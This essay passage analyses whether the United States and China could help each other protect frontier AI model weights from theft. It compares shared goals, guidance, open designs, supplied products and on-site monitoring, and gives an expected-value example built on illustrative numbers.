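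Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A joint computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Engineers might have to explain how their existing systems work to connect the cluster to them, and either side could tamper with the equipment. Evaluations can be sensitive too, since testers may need to share techniques that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities.

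These broad judgements have exceptions. Software for running safety tests counts as infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues think it carries little risk. They also did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area, so cooperating in a low-risk area is not necessarily useful.

They discuss weight security under protocols. A company's actual security measures have to stay confidential, they write, but countries could still develop common technical standards. They give three examples:

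- joint research on cryptography for protecting very large models
- ways for a third party to check a company's security without getting access to the weights, modelled on nuclear inspections
- specifications for connecting AI systems to hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use secret keys without releasing them

Cryptographic standards are a precedent for this kind of sharing. Countries write them together at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), then build their own products to meet them.

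Not all the examples fit the reasons for calling protocols low-risk. A specification for a connection mostly records what engineers already know, but new cryptography would be a joint invention, and a third party who checks a company's security has to learn a lot about it. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing only high-level standards and nothing that reveals weaknesses in existing systems. This is sensible, but it is unclear how much a general standard would help a company that already has a competent security team.

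### How much to exchange

Most proposals for American–Chinese exchange concern misuse of AI. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese specialists, Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines, emergency hotlines, and sharing information about people who try to use AI for attacks. The information sharing could easily extend to people who steal model weights, since a gang that has broken into one AI company may well try others. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor, argues for restricting what criminals can get without limiting either country's AI development.

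Xiao also considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area, and thinks the main obstacles are political. Xiao would begin with emergency contacts in the relevant agencies of each country, who could, among other things, notify each other of AI vulnerabilities. Xiao also advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. The United States did not follow this advice in November, when the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao cites the Claude Code dispute as an example of growing distrust over AI security.

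MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to compare methods without negotiating. Each country would adopt a measure because it was useful, whether or not the other did the same. Their suggested subjects include ways to "harden attack surfaces", or reduce the openings available to an attacker, which is close to weight security. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggested that the governments agree on red lines for several dangers, including model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this too ambitious at this stage, but their objection does not rule out comparing advice on how to prevent theft.

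RAND's 2025 commentary on engaging with China is more sceptical of technical exchange. It accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter. This objection applies less to security methods than to training methods, because guarding a model better does not make it more capable. A sceptic could still argue that better security would help China hide its development of military AI from American intelligence.

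Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. McGuire also wants tighter export controls, but does not think they rule out cooperation on safety. Congress has taken a harder line on space, barring NASA since 2011 from working directly with China without special approval, partly for fear that China would take American technology. A similar rule for AI would leave the two countries little to share beyond published documents.

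Chinese officials have reasons for caution too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have recommended the talks as a source of insight into China's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities". A Chinese official who read this would be reluctant to describe weaknesses in a Chinese laboratory's security. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the arrangements and "roll those out to the world". China might therefore resist even good advice if it were presented as an American standard.

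Another practical difficulty is that AI companies know the most about guarding weights, but governments decide what they may share. When the United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent mainly technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. A useful conversation about security would need engineers on both sides with permission to speak.

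### Five forms of help

The form of the help determines what the recipient has to trust. Suppose the United States wants to help Chinese developers limit how fast data can leave their clusters. The same choices would arise if the roles were reversed.

The two governments could agree on a goal that no criminal group should be able to copy a leading model, and let each country decide how to meet it. Chinese developers would not have to trust any American technology. China would also need little trust in the American promise, because better security would protect its own models even if the United States broke its word. The 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war similarly let each country choose its own safeguards. But agreeing on a goal would not give either country the knowledge to reach it, and neither government could easily tell whether the other had succeeded.

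American engineers could publish advice on how low to set the limit, where to put it and what should trigger an alarm. Chinese developers would have to trust the advice, but they could test it first.

Flawed security guidance can go uncorrected for years, even when it is public. In 2006 NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number standard that the NSA is suspected of weakening. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out a possible backdoor the following year, but NIST did not advise against using the method until 2013, after the Snowden leaks. A recipient can partly protect itself by checking whether the rival's own companies follow the same guidance, since bad advice would then expose American models too. Published guidance would also have to leave out details that would help criminals more than defenders.

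The Americans could publish the circuits and software for a device that enforces the limit. Chinese engineers would study the design, change whatever they disliked and make the device in a Chinese factory. They would have to trust their tools, their factory and their own ability to find a hidden weakness. Argentina's navy missed the weakness in its replacement cipher, but only a small circle could examine that cipher, whereas many outsiders can examine a public design. Chinese companies already make processors based on RISC-V, an open specification that began at the University of California, Berkeley.

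An American company could sell a finished device that limits how much data can leave the building. As with a finished nuclear lock, the buyer would have to trust the maker, everyone who handled the device in transit, and every later update. A device that lifted the limit when it received a secret signal would pass ordinary tests, and it would sit on the route stolen weights would take out. Attestation would not remove the problem, because the buyer would still have to trust the maker to vouch for the device's keys.

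The risk is smaller for simple products, such as the fences and alarms that Pakistan accepted. A data limiter with no software to update would be easier to accept than an antivirus program.

A rival could provide staff or monitoring on site. For example, American specialists could install the limit on a Chinese developer's cluster, watch the traffic leaving it and help investigate alarms. The developer would have to trust them not to copy data, recruit employees or leave equipment behind. Even honest specialists would learn how the building's security worked, and their government could ask them about it when they got home.

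Rivals have accepted each other's staff for narrower purposes. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two sides had agreed beforehand what equipment the visitors could bring and what they would measure, and the visitors left afterwards. Permanent monitoring inside an AI data centre would be much more intrusive. Inspectors from a neutral country might be easier to accept, but each rival would have to believe that the other had not recruited them.

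If a rival shares only a goal, guidance or an open design, the recipient can keep the rival's people and equipment out of the data centre. A product or a monitoring team can help more with less work, but it puts something the rival may control close to the weights.

### When a rival's product would be worth using

A developer can compare these options by estimating how much theft each would prevent and how much it might enable. The numbers below are invented.

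Suppose criminals have a 10% chance of stealing a developer's weights in a given year, and a rival state has a 20% chance. A company from the rival state offers a security product that would cut the criminals' chance to 4%. But if the product is compromised, the rival state's chance rises to 60%.

The product lowers the risk of theft by criminals by 6 percentage points, but a compromised product raises the risk of theft by the rival by 40 points. If the developer would lose the same amount in either kind of theft, it should use the product only if it thinks the chance of compromise is below 6/40, or 15%.

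At a 10% chance of compromise, the expected increase in the rival's theft is 10% of 40, or 4 points, which leaves a net gain of 2 points. If the developer instead builds its own version from a published design, it gets only 80% of the benefit, or 4.8 points, but the chance of compromise is just 1%, which increases expected theft by 0.4 points. The net gain is 4.4 points, more than twice that of the finished product.

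Theft by the rival may well do more harm than theft by criminals. A rival state has the computers and engineers to make full use of a stolen model, and might use it for weapons or to overtake the developer. One point in the table is the loss the developer should expect from a 1% chance of theft by criminals. If theft by the rival is *k* times as harmful, the net gain from the supplied product is 6 − 40*ck* points, and the highest acceptable value of *c*, the chance of compromise, is 15% divided by *k*.

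| Cost of theft by the rival, compared with criminals | Highest acceptable chance of compromise for the supplied product | Net gain from the supplied product at a 10% chance | Net gain from the home-built version at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 30% | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| The same | 15% | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 times as much | 5% | −6.0 | 3.6 |
| 10 times as much | 1.5% | −34.0 | 0.8 |

If the supplied product has a 10% chance of being compromised, it stops being worthwhile once theft by the rival would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as theft by criminals. For the home-built version, the threshold is 12 times. A developer that feared criminals more, perhaps because they might use the model to make a biological weapon, could accept a riskier product, but in this example it would still do slightly better by building its own.

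Inspection may not change the buyer's decision. In the earlier example, a clean result still left the buyer's suspicion at about 15%. At that level, the product would almost exactly break even here if the two thefts were equally damaging, but would fall far short if theft by the rival were three times as damaging.

The result also depends on what else the developer could buy. If a domestic product could cut the criminals' chance from 10% to 5%, the rival's product would add only 1 more percentage point of protection. The developer should prefer the rival's product only if the chance of compromise is below 2.5%, assuming equal losses and a domestic product that gives the rival no extra access. Both the United States and China have large security industries, so their developers would probably face a choice closer to this one.

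A developer with very poor security has less to lose from a compromised product. If the rival already had a 50% chance of stealing the weights, and the product raised this by only 10 percentage points to 60%, the break-even chance would be 60%. The developer would usually do better to make the rival's theft harder, but the smaller added risk helps explain why a small company might accept a product that a well-guarded laboratory would refuse.

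A device that benefits companies on average can still endanger a whole country. If every Chinese developer bought the same American device, one backdoor could expose all their models at once. A government might refuse the device for that reason, even if each company expected to gain from it.

### Whether guidance alone is too weak

AI companies already know the basics of guarding weights. If they neglect those basics, the likely reasons are cost and inconvenience, which another document will not change. This is a serious objection to relying on guidance, particularly guidance general enough for rivals to share.

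Guidance can compete with a risky product even if it helps much less, though. In the example, advice that provided a third of the product's benefit would reduce the risk from criminals by 2 points. If the advice carried no real chance of compromise, it would be as good as the supplied product with a 10% chance of compromise. If theft by the rival did three times as much harm, that product would leave the developer 6 points worse off, so even useless advice would be better.

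Governments can also strengthen guidance by enforcing it at home. If both countries agreed that their most dangerous models needed RAND's level 3, each could write the requirement into its own law and send its own inspectors. Companies that had put off expensive measures would have to pay for them, but could buy the equipment from suppliers they trusted. Each government would still largely have to trust the other to enforce the requirement, but its own companies would be safer.

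Some exchanges could be more specific without giving the rival any access. If a criminal group broke into an American AI company, the United States could tell China how the attackers got in, what malware they used and which internet addresses they controlled. Chinese companies could check this against their own records before acting on it. The new incident channel would suit such warnings if the two governments agreed to include theft. The United States may also have something to learn from China about incident reporting. RAND noted in 2025 that all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American officials were still looking for a good approach.

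Warnings about software flaws need more care. Microsoft, for example, limits what it tells Chinese partners about them. The two countries could wait until a fix was available, or describe how to block an attack without explaining how to carry it out. This would be somewhat slower, but neither country would be giving the other a new way to attack.

Guidance is least adequate at levels 4 and 5, where developers may need new hardware and years of work to keep out a leading intelligence agency. But a rival state is a poor source of help at these levels because its own agencies are among the attackers the developer is trying to stop. The developer would do better to turn to its own government, domestic suppliers or companies in countries it trusts.
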